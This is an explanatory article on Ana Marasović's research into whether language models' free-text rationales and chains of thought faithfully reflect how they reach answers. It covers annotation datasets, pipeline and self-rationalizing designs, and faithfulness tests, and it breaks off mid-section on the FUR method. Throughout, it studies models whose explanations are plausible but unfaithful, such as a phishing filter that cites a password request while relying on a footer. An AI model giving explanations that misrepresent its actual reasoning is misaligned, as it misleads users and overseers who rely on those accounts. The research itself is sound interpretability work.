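# Ana Marasović on free-text rationales and whether models' self-explanations are faithful

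## Marasović's work and what counts as an explanation

Ana Marasović is a computer scientist at the University of Utah who studies the explanations that language models write for their own answers. A model that flags a clause in a contract will usually give a reason if asked, and the reason often reads well. Much of her research concerns whether the model used that reason. It may have reached its answer some other way and then written what a person would expect to read. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls such self-explanations "questionably faithful", partly because a model produces them by the same process as its predictions and has no separate access to how that process ran.

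Marasović studied mathematics at the University of Zagreb and finished a PhD in computational linguistics at Heidelberg University in 2019. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), she was a Young Investigator at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, from March 2019 to June 2022, with a courtesy appointment at the University of Washington. In July 2022 she moved to the Kahlert School of Computing at the University of Utah, which lists her as an assistant professor. She is also a faculty fellow of One-U RAI, the university's responsible AI initiative, which reported in September 2026 that she had received two teaching awards. She has written almost all of her research with co-authors, and students or collaborators led much of it.

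### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's plausibility is how well it seems to a human reader to support the answer, and its faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process the model used to reach that answer. Researchers often conflated the two. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that this was dangerous as well as imprecise.

Suppose a company uses a model to catch phishing emails. An email asks the reader to confirm a password, and the model labels it as phishing and adds, "The sender asks for a password, which a real bank would not do." Any security trainer would accept that explanation. But suppose nearly all the phishing emails in the training data had the same footer, and the model learned to rely on it almost entirely. Removing the footer would then change the label, while removing the password request would not.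 The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The same explanation of the same email would be faithful if it came from a model that does react to password requests, so a reader cannot tell from the wording whether it is faithful.

That is roughly why Jacovi and Goldberg want no human ratings in a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They are especially wary of text generators that learn from human-written explanations, because this training pushes the generator towards what people find convincing and does not guarantee faithfulness. In their worst case, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation convincing, and mistakes it for the model's reasoning.

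Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than require it to be perfect. An explanation approximates the model's process and so loses information, and a determined critic can always find some input where the explanation doesn't match that process. They think the field learns little from a long run of such counterexamples. With measures of degree, a researcher could call a method faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a certain region of inputs. They left the construction of those measures as an open problem.

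The distinction also applies to a chain of thought, the reasoning steps a language model writes before its answer. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), which Marasović co-wrote, describes these as steps that the model "supposedly used". Steps written before the answer can influence it, unlike a justification added afterwards, but experiments are needed to determine whether they did.

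### Three kinds of explanation and three uses

Models learn to write plausible explanations largely from people, so it matters what people wrote and what instructions they had. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of explanations that justify the correct answer to a task. More than 90% of the datasets came from human annotators, whether crowdworkers, students, experts or the researchers themselves, and all but one were in English.

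One of their examples comes from E-SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). In this example, the premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track", the hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard", and the correct label is contradiction.

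A highlight is an explanation made of selected parts of the input. For the race dog, it might be the words "track" and "yard". A free-text rationale explains the answer in ordinary sentences, whose words need not come from the input. The E-SNLI annotator wrote, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Neither the premise nor the hypothesis contains that fact. A highlight can mark the two places, but the reader has to know already why a dog can't be in both. This seems to be the main argument for free text in tasks that require background knowledge.

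Wiegreffe and Marasović call a third kind structured explanations, which people write in natural language but under rules about their form. In the WorldTree datasets, for example, explanations for elementary-school science questions are chains of single-sentence facts linked by shared words. The first version has about six facts per question. The review's tables have 24 entries for highlights, 27 for free text and 14 for structured explanations. E-SNLI and both versions of another dataset, CoS-E, count twice because their annotators both highlighted words and wrote sentences.

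Researchers use these human explanations as extra training data to make a model better at the task, and to train models that produce a rationale along with each answer. They also score a model's explanations by how closely they agree with the human ones.

### How annotators wrote E-SNLI and CoS-E

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, added explanations to an existing collection of about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. They had a practical reason to think explanations would be worth the expense, because accidental cues in the wording were a much poorer guide to explanations than to labels. A model given only the hypothesis (the second sentence of each pair) can guess the label correctly about two times in three, because certain words tend to go with certain labels, as "sleeping" does with contradiction. When Camburu and colleagues trained such a model to write explanations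 instead, only about 7 of the first 100 were correct, compared with 66 correct labels from a similar model trained to predict labels.

Crowdworkers saw each premise and hypothesis with the correct label. They first highlighted the words they thought essential, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. The explanation had to make sense to someone who had not seen the pair, and software blocked anything under three tokens or copied from the input. The researchers also listed templates they considered uninformative, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and sent back the 11% of explanations that closely resembled one to be rewritten. In a sample of 1,000 they graded by hand, the error rate was 9.62% overall but nearly 20% for entailment pairs, where workers tended to justify one part of the hypothesis and skip the rest.

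In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) built CoS-E by adding human explanations to CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. For a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, the answer is "have fun" and the explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Workers again saw the correct answer first and highlighted words before writing. The controls were looser than for E-SNLI, with one annotator per question and a four-word minimum for explanations. Rajani and colleagues conceded that many explanations "remain noisy" after their checks.

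### What agreement with a human explanation measures

In both projects, the annotator knew the right answer and worked backwards from it, which affected the results. A model that Rajani and colleagues trained on only the questions and answer choices got 63.8% right on their development set. When they added the human explanations in both training and testing, accuracy rose to 89.8%, a comparison they called unfair because the person explaining had seen the answer. For E-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues found that a classifier could recover the correct label from the explanation alone 96.83% of the time.

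A human explanation of this sort gives reasons why a label is correct and contains no information about any model. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore treat overlap between a model's highlights and human ones as evidence of plausibility only. This limitation matters most when the model is wrong, because that is when a user would most like to know what happened, and the dataset has no human explanation for the wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg hold for a similar reason that tests of faithfulness should not rely on correct labels, since tests that do so tend to measure what people believe the model should have done.

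The explanations are also an imperfect record of human reasoning. Annotators often explain a label that someone else assigned, and they may disagree with it when the example is ambiguous. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe an explanation from an annotator who is unsure of the label as "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They would prefer the same person to give both the label and the explanation or, if that isn't possible, for the explainer to be asked whether they accept the label. For some tasks, such as spotting deception, people may explain badly even after intensive training.

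A further problem is that a highlight can be sufficient without being comprehensive. It is sufficient if it is enough to give the answer without the rest of the input, and comprehensive if it includes all the evidence for that answer. For example, if a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that they won't "waste any more words on it", the first phrase alone is sufficient for the label "negative", but a comprehensive highlight must include both phrases.

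Researchers test whether a model's highlight is faithful by erasure. They run the model on the highlighted words alone and check that the prediction holds (sufficiency), then delete those words, run the model on the remainder and check that the prediction changes (comprehensiveness). Suppose a positive review contains the word "great" twice and the highlight marks one of them. The highlight is a good justification, but after the deletion the model can still use the other "great". The prediction doesn't change, and the experimenter can't tell whether the highlight was unfaithful or merely incomplete. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that comprehensiveness is a way to make faithfulness measurable, not a condition of a valid explanation. They do treat sufficiency as a condition.

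If researchers train a model to produce comprehensive highlights and then compare them with human highlights that stop at the first good piece of evidence, the mismatch will lower the model's plausibility score even if its highlights are correct. Anyone who wants to measure both properties should therefore ask annotators for comprehensive highlights from the start. Inferring from a dataset's description whether its highlights are comprehensive is unreliable, because two earlier groups had characterized the highlights in the fact-checking dataset FEVER in opposite ways.

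Highlighting words in the input can't justify some labels. In one neutral pair from E-SNLI, the premise describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the hypothesis describes a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. The label is neutral because the premise doesn't mention running, and an annotator can't highlight words that aren't there. Likewise, online comments in the WikiAttack dataset are labeled "no attack" because they contain nothing offensive. A free-text rationale can explain either label in a sentence. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise researchers to ask whether highlights can explain a label before collecting any.

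Free-text explanations can also be repetitive, and whether this is a flaw is disputed. Camburu and other colleagues later found that E-SNLI explanations, even after all the filtering and rewriting, still largely followed 28 templates, each tied to a label, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. They called this a natural consequence of the task. Wiegreffe and Marasović largely agree and doubt that every template-like explanation is uninformative. The templates partly support this view. "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" fits any neutral pair and adds nothing, but "X is another form of Y" identifies the particular link that makes the entailment hold. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise running a pilot study of how people explain a task and, if a structure emerges, building it into the instructions. But models trained on such data also write in templates, so the dataset's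 creators should warn its users.

### Errors in the data and proposed repairs

Other repetition can't be justified this way. In version 1.11 of CoS-E, Wiegreffe and Marasović found "rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" given as the explanation for 529 different questions, nearly 5% of the dataset. They think a single annotator probably pasted it in. "Health complications" appears 134 times, once to explain why someone fills a printer with ink, and variants of "this word is the most relevant" appear another 522 times. Models trained on this data learn some of these explanations, and sensible explanations score lower in evaluation because they don't match them.

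E-SNLI is cleaner, but they worried about how many explanations each worker had written, which Camburu and colleagues report as 860 on average. Earlier research on other language datasets had shown that when a few people write most of the examples, a model can learn the writers' habits instead of the task.

Their main proposal is to collect and edit, meaning that one group of workers, or an automatic method, drafts explanations and other workers correct them. A few explanation datasets already had a second group judge the drafts and throw out the bad ones. Editing also brings a second person's wording into each example. The evidence for it came mostly from related tasks. When Bowman and colleagues re-collected hypotheses for natural language inference, part of the data had fewer accidental cues if workers edited existing sentences than if they wrote new ones. In 2021, the same benefit for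 explanations was still an expectation, though a reasonable one. Close supervision also seems to help. For VCR, a dataset of questions about images, annotators had to pass a qualifying exam and the lead author reviewed their work every 48 hours. Its creators report that almost every rationale is unique.

Wiegreffe and Marasović also want datasets to include several explanations for each example when more than one would be acceptable. E-SNLI's test set has three per sentence pair, and different annotators' explanations shared little wording, so a model judged against only one can score lower for a good explanation that differs from it. Finally, they ask for datasheets, which document how a dataset was made. A datasheet for E-SNLI would state that annotators had to write explanations that made sense without the sentence pair, and that free-text rationales can be valid without meeting this rule.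 Without such a note, researchers may build the rule into their systems, for instance by having one model answer from another model's rationale alone.

Researchers still use these datasets. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), which examines how compressing a model affects its self-explanations, uses E-SNLI and ECQA, a 2021 set of newly collected explanations for CommonsenseQA. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses both and adds ComVE, in which a model identifies the statement that goes against common sense and explains why.

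## Models trained or prompted to explain their answers

Datasets such as E-SNLI and CoS-E allowed researchers to train models to explain their answers, and Marasović and her co-authors tried several ways of doing so between 2020 and 2022. Most of their models had between 100 million and 3 billion parameters, the largest was a version of GPT-3, and all of them came before today's chatbots. The findings about the link between an answer and its explanation remain more relevant than the models' scores.

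### Rationales for questions about pictures

Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020), in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, trained the language model GPT-2 to write rationales for answers to questions about pictures. GPT-2 handles only text, so three other systems described each picture for it. One listed the objects, another identified the main activity and who or what took part in it, and a third guessed what had happened before, what would happen next and what the people intended. GPT-2 received these descriptions as words or numerical vectors, along with the question and the correct answer.

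Crowdworkers then judged whether each rationale supported the answer, given the picture. On VCR, which uses film scenes, 53% of judgments were positive for a GPT-2 with no visual information. Adding the guesses about events and intentions as text raised this to 61%, compared with 87% for human rationales. It also raised the share of judgments that found nothing foreign to the scene from 61% to 70%. When raters judged support for the answer without looking at the picture, the GPT-2 with no visual information scored 71%, so much of what it wrote was sensible in general but wrong for the scene.

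The gains didn't extend to every task. Visual information lowered the scores when the picture entailed a statement, perhaps because the human explanations in the training data referred to a written description that GPT-2 never received. In *On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning* (2022), Palaskar, Bhagia and colleagues later compared several ways of combining images and text and found that no type of model was best across tasks, datasets and amounts of training data.

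In the 2020 study, the researchers gave GPT-2 the correct answer each time, and it generated a rationale for that answer. Because GPT-2 had not chosen the answer, its rationales could not show anything about how a model reaches one.

### Pipelines and self-rationalizing models

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) compares two designs for systems that both choose an answer and explain it. In a pipeline, one model writes a rationale, and a second, separately trained model answers from that rationale without the original question. A self-rationalizing model is a single model that produces both the answer and the rationale.

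Pipelines are appealing because the second model gets little besides the rationale, so it has to base its answer on that. Most earlier pipelines used highlights, often for tasks like judging whether a review is positive, where a few words of the input can be enough to determine the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted to know whether pipelines also work for questions that need background knowledge.

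One CoS-E question is about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". In a pipeline, the first model reads the question and choices and ideally writes, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The second model must then choose an answer from that sentence and the three choices, without the question. A self-rationalizing model reads the question and choices and writes the answer ("have fun") followed by an explanation, in one string of text.

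The researchers built both designs from T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, so the pipeline had twice as many parameters as the other design. They also trained comparison models that answered with either no rationale or a human-written one.

| Accuracy (%) | E-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no rationale | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Self-rationalizing model | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |
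| Pipeline | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Answer from the human rationale alone | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Answer from the question and the human rationale | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |

Despite its extra parameters, the pipeline did worse on every dataset, and by more than ten points on both versions of CoS-E. One reason is that its first model must implicitly guess the answer to write a rationale, though its training included no answers. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the pipeline's second model rationales from the self-rationalizing model instead, its accuracy on CoS-E v1.0 rose from 53.47% to 62.00%. They also point out that some datasets label the same text for several tasks, such as identifying the meaning of each word and what each pronoun refers to. A model that wrote rationales from the text alone would give the same rationale for every task.

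The other reason is that the rationales are not sufficient. The last two rows of the table use human rationales, which rules out poor machine writing as the cause. Adding the question to these rationales still raised scores by 5.58 points on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on v1.11. People write explanations for readers who know the question, so they leave out what the question already says. "A woman is not a person" could explain either a contradiction or an entailment, depending on the sentence pair. On E-SNLI the gain was only 1.05 points, probably because the annotators had instructions to write explanations that made sense on their own.

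The 5.58 figure is probably a better guide than the 12.21, because version 1.11 contains many irrelevant explanations, like the one about rivers and valleys, and the question is bound to help when the rationale is useless. But either figure is a problem for pipelines on this kind of task, since a pipeline makes the answer depend on the rationale by withholding information needed to answer correctly.

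### A score for rationale quality

To compare rationales without paying people to read them, Wiegreffe and colleagues used an automatic score. Write I for the input (the question and choices), R for the rationale and O for the output (the answer). Then

rationale quality = acc(IR→O) − acc(I→O)

The first term is the accuracy of a model that answers from the input and the rationale, and the second is the accuracy of a model that answers from the input alone. The score is how many points the rationale adds. For human rationales on CoS-E v1.0, it is 90.42 − 69.16, or 21.26.

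The self-rationalizing model's rationales scored −6.21 on the same dataset and the pipeline's −12.11. A negative score means the answering model would have done better without the rationale. This happens because a model that has chosen the wrong answer tends to write an explanation for that answer, which misleads the model that reads it. A low score can therefore come from bad explanations or from good explanations of bad answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their score can't separate the two. The more common metric, simulatability, avoids this problem by measuring how well a rationale helps someone predict the model's own answer, right or wrong. They couldn't use it because their experiments with noise often left no recognizable answer to predict. As a check, one of them scored 60 examples from both E-SNLI and CoS-E v1.11 by hand and agreed with the automatic score 82.5% of the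 time.

Human rationales are still useful by this kind of measure, even with newer models. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025), human explanations improved accuracy on E-SNLI by around 20–30% and helped considerably more than model-written ones. On a second dataset, though, human explanations lowered the accuracy of two of the models by around 10%, so the value of an explanation depends on the task and on the model that receives it.

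### Two tests of whether the answer and the rationale are connected

The self-rationalizing model was more accurate than the pipeline, but nothing in its design ties the explanation to the answer. A large model might learn to answer questions and to imitate human explanations as two separate skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests to detect this.

They call the first robustness equivalence. A language model represents each input token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added random noise with a mean of zero to these embeddings, raised its variance in steps, and observed how the answers and rationales changed. If one stays stable while the other gets much worse, the two can't be strongly connected.

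On CoS-E v1.0, the model's answers and explanations both held up to a noise variance of 15 and failed from 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" at 10 and explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20 it gave no usable answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 30 it only repeated "a indigestion". The rationale quality score was lowest at 20 and then recovered somewhat, presumably because the answering model ignores complete gibberish, so the researchers counted everything past the low point as a failure. They drew the same conclusion from E-SNLI and CoS-E v1.11.

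The second test, feature importance agreement, asks whether the same parts of the input matter to both outputs. It measures importance with gradients, which indicate how much a tiny change in a token's embedding would change the model's score for each token it writes. For input token i with embedding xᵢ, the importance to the answer is

a(xᵢ) = Σₖ ‖∇ lₖ‖₁

where lₖ is the model's score for the k-th token of the answer, ∇ lₖ is the gradient of that score with respect to xᵢ, and the bars with the subscript 1 add up the absolute sizes of the gradient's components. Summing over the tokens of the rationale instead gives the importance to the rationale.

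The researchers then masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens in every example, retrained the model on what was left and compared the results with those from masking random tokens. They first confirmed that masking the tokens important to an output harmed that output more than random masking did. They then found that masking the tokens important to the answer lowered the quality of the rationales, and that masking those important to the rationale lowered the accuracy of the answers. Both effects were larger than those of random masking on all three datasets.

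If a rationale describes how the model got its answer, damage to either the rationale or the answer should show up in the other, so a model that failed these tests could not be faithful. But many unfaithful models would pass, and Wiegreffe and colleagues write that their measurements address "only necessary and not sufficient properties".

A model might pass this test just because its answers and explanations share parameters. The noise is added to the input, and the same encoder (the part of T5 that reads the input) processes it for both outputs, so enough noise will ruin both, however they are related. At a variance of 20, the model barely produced sentences, let alone reasons. Part of the fall in accuracy came from formatting errors, because the researchers had to count an answer as wrong when the model left out the marker between the answer and the explanation.

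The masking test is harder to pass by accident. Still, "hamburger" and "friends" matter to any sensible answer to that question and to any sensible explanation of the answer. Two models that share no parameters, one trained to answer and the other to explain, might well depend on the same words, and a comparison with random masking can't rule this out.

T5 also wrote the answer first, so its explanation could depend on the answer without describing how the model reached it. The phishing filter described earlier relies on a footer but cites the request for a password. If masking the footers makes it mislabel more emails, it will also explain more wrong labels, and its rationale quality score will fall along with its accuracy. The filter would pass that half of the test even though its explanations are entirely unfaithful. The tests do provide evidence against the real possibility that labeling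 and explaining are wholly separate skills. To go further, experimenters have to alter the written reasoning or the parameters behind it, as later work did.

### Explaining from a few examples

E-SNLI has explanations for more than half a million sentence pairs, but few tasks will ever have that many. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) asked how well a model could learn to explain its answers from 48 examples. They built the Few Explanations Benchmark (FEB) from four existing datasets: E-SNLI, the commonsense datasets ECQA and ComVE, and SBIC, which covers whether a social media post is offensive and, if so, what it implies about a group. They left out CoS-E as too noisy. Because results from so few examples depend heavily on which ones the model gets, they repeated each main experiment with 60 random selections.

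Much of the work went into the format of the examples, on the idea that a model learns faster from examples that resemble its earlier training. Marasović and her colleagues tried a fill-in-the-blank format (54.1% average accuracy), an imitation of the most similar task in T5's training (59.6%), and a question-and-answer format with UnifiedQA, a version of T5 further trained on many question-answering datasets (62.8%). Small details had large effects. On E-SNLI, asking UnifiedQA "what is this?" gave 40.7% accuracy, and labeling the two sentences "premise" and "hypothesis" raised it to 75.0%.

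For the human ratings, crowdworkers first had to pick the correct answer themselves, which checked that they understood the task. (The researchers dropped this step for ECQA, where they couldn't teach workers to choose reliably among several likely answers.) The workers then saw a human explanation and a model's explanation and said whether each justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as two thirds, "weak no" as one third and "no" as zero. For each model and dataset, three people rated each of 360 examples that the model had answered correctly.

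On a plausibility scale from 0 to 100, GPT-3's explanations averaged 50.6, compared with 76.3 for human explanations and 43.4 for those of the best UnifiedQA model, which has about 3 billion parameters. Larger models wrote more plausible explanations on every dataset. The 3-billion-parameter models answered more accurately than GPT-3 on three of the four datasets, but their explanations were less plausible on all four. GPT-3 was left out of the format search because evaluating a single prompt cost $1,050.

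The inoffensive posts in SBIC raise the overall averages a little for both GPT-3 and people. These posts all have the same explanation, that the post "does not imply anything offensive", and the models learned to repeat it. GPT-3 scored 72.7 on SBIC as a whole but 52.6 on the offensive posts. Counting only the offensive posts would lower the overall averages to about 46 for GPT-3 and 73 for people. Both did poorly on entailment, where GPT-3 scored 27.1 and the human explanations scored 63.5. The raters also disagreed a good deal in places. On ECQA, their agreement about GPT-3's explanations was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so GPT-3's score of 45.1 on that dataset is rough.

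### How people rate newer models' explanations

Human raters no longer clearly prefer human explanations. In *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025), six annotators compared a language model's explanations with those of human experts for ten claims that had circulated as rumors. On a five-point scale, the model's explanations scored about the same as the experts' for soundness (3.67 against 3.63), higher for persuasiveness (4.12 against 3.67), and clearly lower only for conciseness. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), another small study, which included questions from ECQA, three graduate students gave explanations from two Llama models an average of 2.92 out of 3 for plausibility. The samples are small and the scales and raters differ from those of FEB, so these results don't measure how much models have improved since GPT-3, but they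 do suggest that the 26-point gap of 2021 is out of date.

Greater detail may be part of the reason. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), a paper on explanations of unusual outcomes in pictures, model-written explanations averaged 3.46 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 2.29 for human-written ones.

High ratings are not evidence of faithfulness, however. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) examined which qualities predict the rationales people prefer, using answers from GPT-4 and other models of its time to mostly mathematical and logical questions. The most consistent predictors were correctness, plausibility and completeness. Faithfulness was among the top five in only one of their eight analyses, which is not surprising, since readers can't see the computation behind a rationale. FEB's raters judged only explanations of correct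 answers, but a convincing explanation does harm when the answer is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two 2026 studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

### Rationales and spurious cues

Even if a model's explanations are unreliable as reports, learning to write them might improve the model. Human rationales contain the reasons for an answer, so training on them could steer a model towards those reasons and away from accidental cues, such as the word "sleeping" being associated with contradiction. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* by training over 700 models. They started with six language models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters, and trained separate versions of each to give answers alone or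 answers followed by rationales. The training sets had between 1,000 and 100,000 examples for language inference and up to 7,598 for commonsense questions.

To measure reliance on cues, they found words that appeared unusually often with a particular answer in the training data. They picked out the "hard" test examples, where those words point to the wrong answer, and the "easy" ones, where they point to the right one. A model that depends on the cues will do much worse on the hard examples. For language inference, they also used two test sets that other researchers had designed to catch models that rely on surface features.

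With little training data, training on rationales made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust on language inference. With more data, it tended to make them less robust, except for the larger BART model. Results for T5 were mixed, and rationale training hurt it on one of the specially designed test sets at every data size. On commonsense questions, the improvements on hard examples were mostly within measurement error. Within each family, the larger model generally gained more or lost less, but it is unclear what would happen in models hundreds of times bigger. The losses in robustness mean that a model can learn to write the reasons people give while relying more on cues those people would reject.

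The content of the rationales mattered. Ross and colleagues considered whether writing any extra text might help by keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. They trained the larger BART model on 1,000 language inference examples with the rationales shuffled, so that each one explained a different example. The real rationales had raised accuracy on the hard examples by about 2 points, and the shuffled ones lowered it by about 2.5.

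On hard commonsense questions, accuracy rose by 2.2 points with rationales explaining why the correct answer was right and fell by 3.7 points with rationales explaining why the other choices were wrong. The second kind is about twice as long, but it still lowered accuracy when the researchers cut it to the same maximum length. They suspect the difference comes from how closely a rationale keeps to the topic of the correct answer.

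## Whether a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer

Unlike the explanations from T5, a chain of thought comes before the answer, so a simple test is to leave out the chain and see whether the answer changes.

### Answering with and without the chain

Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a model each multiple-choice question twice, once with a chain of thought and once without, and scored unfaithfulness as the share of questions on which the two answers agreed. They argued that if the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the chain, and there is no strong reason to think the chain is faithful. They also tried more laborious tests, such as cutting the chain short or putting a mistake in it. The simple score predicted the results of those tests well, so they used it to compare models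 of different sizes.

Lanham and colleagues ran eight benchmarks on one family of Anthropic models, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Unfaithfulness fell as the models grew to 13 billion parameters, then rose again. They concluded that a model seems to produce faithful chains of thought only when it is capable enough at the task but not too capable. If that were true in general, anyone who needed faithful explanations might have to use a less accurate model.

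In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) tested whether the pattern holds for other models. They could not get Anthropic's models in every size, so they assumed the original result was valid and repeated the experiment on the same benchmarks with three open families: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with the larger FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion) and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion).

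Bentham and colleagues partly reproduced the V-shaped relationship between model size and unfaithfulness. The Pythia models showed a V, but their unfaithfulness was lowest at 1 billion parameters. Unfaithfulness tended to rise with size in Llama 2, and FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend without FLAN-UL2. On addition problems, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 looked most faithful for both two-digit and three-digit numbers. Bentham and colleagues had expected unfaithfulness to be lowest at a smaller size for the easier sums, but with only three sizes of Llama 2 they could easily have missed a difference.

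The left side of the V was suspicious because the smallest Pythia model, which gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought on over 98% of questions in most of the benchmarks, was no more accurate than guessing. It was choosing the same letter almost every time. On TruthfulQA, where the correct answer in the original order is always "A", it scored 100% without a chain, but 26% when the researchers shuffled the choices.

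A model that always answers "A" will agree with itself whatever its chain contains. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues measured how often a model picks the same letter when it answers a question twice without a chain, the second time with the choices shuffled. They called this rate N and divided by it:

normalized unfaithfulness = (share of answers that stay the same with a chain) / N

Normalizing the scores flattened most of the V-shaped curve for Pythia, while Llama 2's scores still rose with model size. The normalized scores were also strongly related to accuracy. A straight-line fit to accuracy accounted for 74% of their variation (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% for the original scores (R² = 0.025).

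Bentham and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust the score. They reject the idea that a more accurate model automatically has less faithful chains. Chains from capable models usually read as sensible human reasoning, so the correlation would imply that these models reason differently from people whenever they solve the task well. Bentham and colleagues caution against measuring faithfulness by how often a chain changes the answer.

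### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

Their conclusion seems right, but the figure of 0.74 needs careful interpretation because N depends on accuracy. On four-choice questions, a model that always picks "A" gives the same answer with and without a chain, and the same letter after shuffling, so it scores 1/1 = 1. A model that always answers correctly also gives the same answer with and without a chain, but shuffling leaves the correct answer at its old letter only a quarter of the time, so this model scores 1/(1/4) = 4.

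Suppose a model knows half the answers and says "A" to the rest. Its N is ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = 0.625, and its score is 1.6. All three models have an original score of exactly 1, and none changed an answer because of a chain. The normalized score still rises with accuracy, from 1 to 1.6 to 4, so dividing by N can create a correlation where there was none. Bentham and colleagues do not make this point about the formula.

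However, a second version of the experiment, in the appendix to their paper, suggests that the division is not the main cause. They put the choices in one order for the direct answer and in another for the answer with a chain, then counted how often the model chose the same content. This removes the letter bias without the division. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, agreement fell from 99% to 25% for the smallest Pythia model, but only from 91% to 89% for the largest Llama 2. R² with accuracy was 0.862, higher than with the division.

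The Llama 2 results lead to the same conclusion. Across three model sizes and eight benchmarks, with the choices in the same order both times, the appendix's figures give an R² of about 0.87 between accuracy and the undivided score. The FLAN-T5 figures deserve less weight. On ARC-Easy with the original order of choices, the models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters have identical results to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. So accuracy and the undivided score were already related in models that can do the tasks, and including the small Pythia models obscured this in the overall figure. It is hard to work out exactly how much the division contributes, because the paper has a graph of N but no table.

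One reason for the relationship is that a model that answers a question correctly both with and without a chain of thought gives the same answer both times. The largest Llama 2 got 93.07% of the ARC-Easy questions right without a chain and 90.91% with one, so it must have been right both times on at least 83.98% of them. It would score as highly unfaithful on those questions even if every chain described its computation perfectly.

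### From editing the text to editing the model

Bentham and colleagues similarly suspected that a capable model might hold the information in a chain of thought in its parameters and use it even when nobody asks for the reasoning. The model would then not need to write out the chain to reach its answer, but the chain would still accurately describe how it got there. They proposed that future researchers find the parameters behind each step, alter them, and compare the effect on the answer with that of altering random parameters.

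Parcalabescu and Frank raised a related objection to most tests that alter the text. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2024), they argued that such tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit with one another, rather than whether an explanation matches the model's internal computation. When they ran several of the tests side by side, the results differed widely between models and datasets. Their own measure compares how much each part of the input contributes to the chain and to the answer, much like the feature importance test of 2021.

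Editing a model's chain of thought and checking whether its answer changes may reveal little about what the model was using before. For example, StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, includes one about whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A Llama model begins its chain by writing that he is a skilled rapper, which doesn't make him good at math. If an experimenter deletes that sentence, the model may still give the same answer because it has the fact in its parameters. If the experimenter replaces the sentence with one calling Eminem a talented mathematician, the model may change its answer simply because the new sentence is in the prompt.

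In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) separate two properties. Contextual faithfulness is how far the answer depends on the reasoning written in the prompt, and researchers test it by altering that text. Parametric faithfulness is how far the written reasoning matches what the model uses from its parameters. Testing it requires altering the parameters, which they do with a method called FUR (Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps). The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language processing.

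### How FUR works

The experimenters ask the model a multiple-choice question directly, then again with a chain of thought, and keep the question only if the two answers agree. They split the chain into sentences and treat each sentence as a step.

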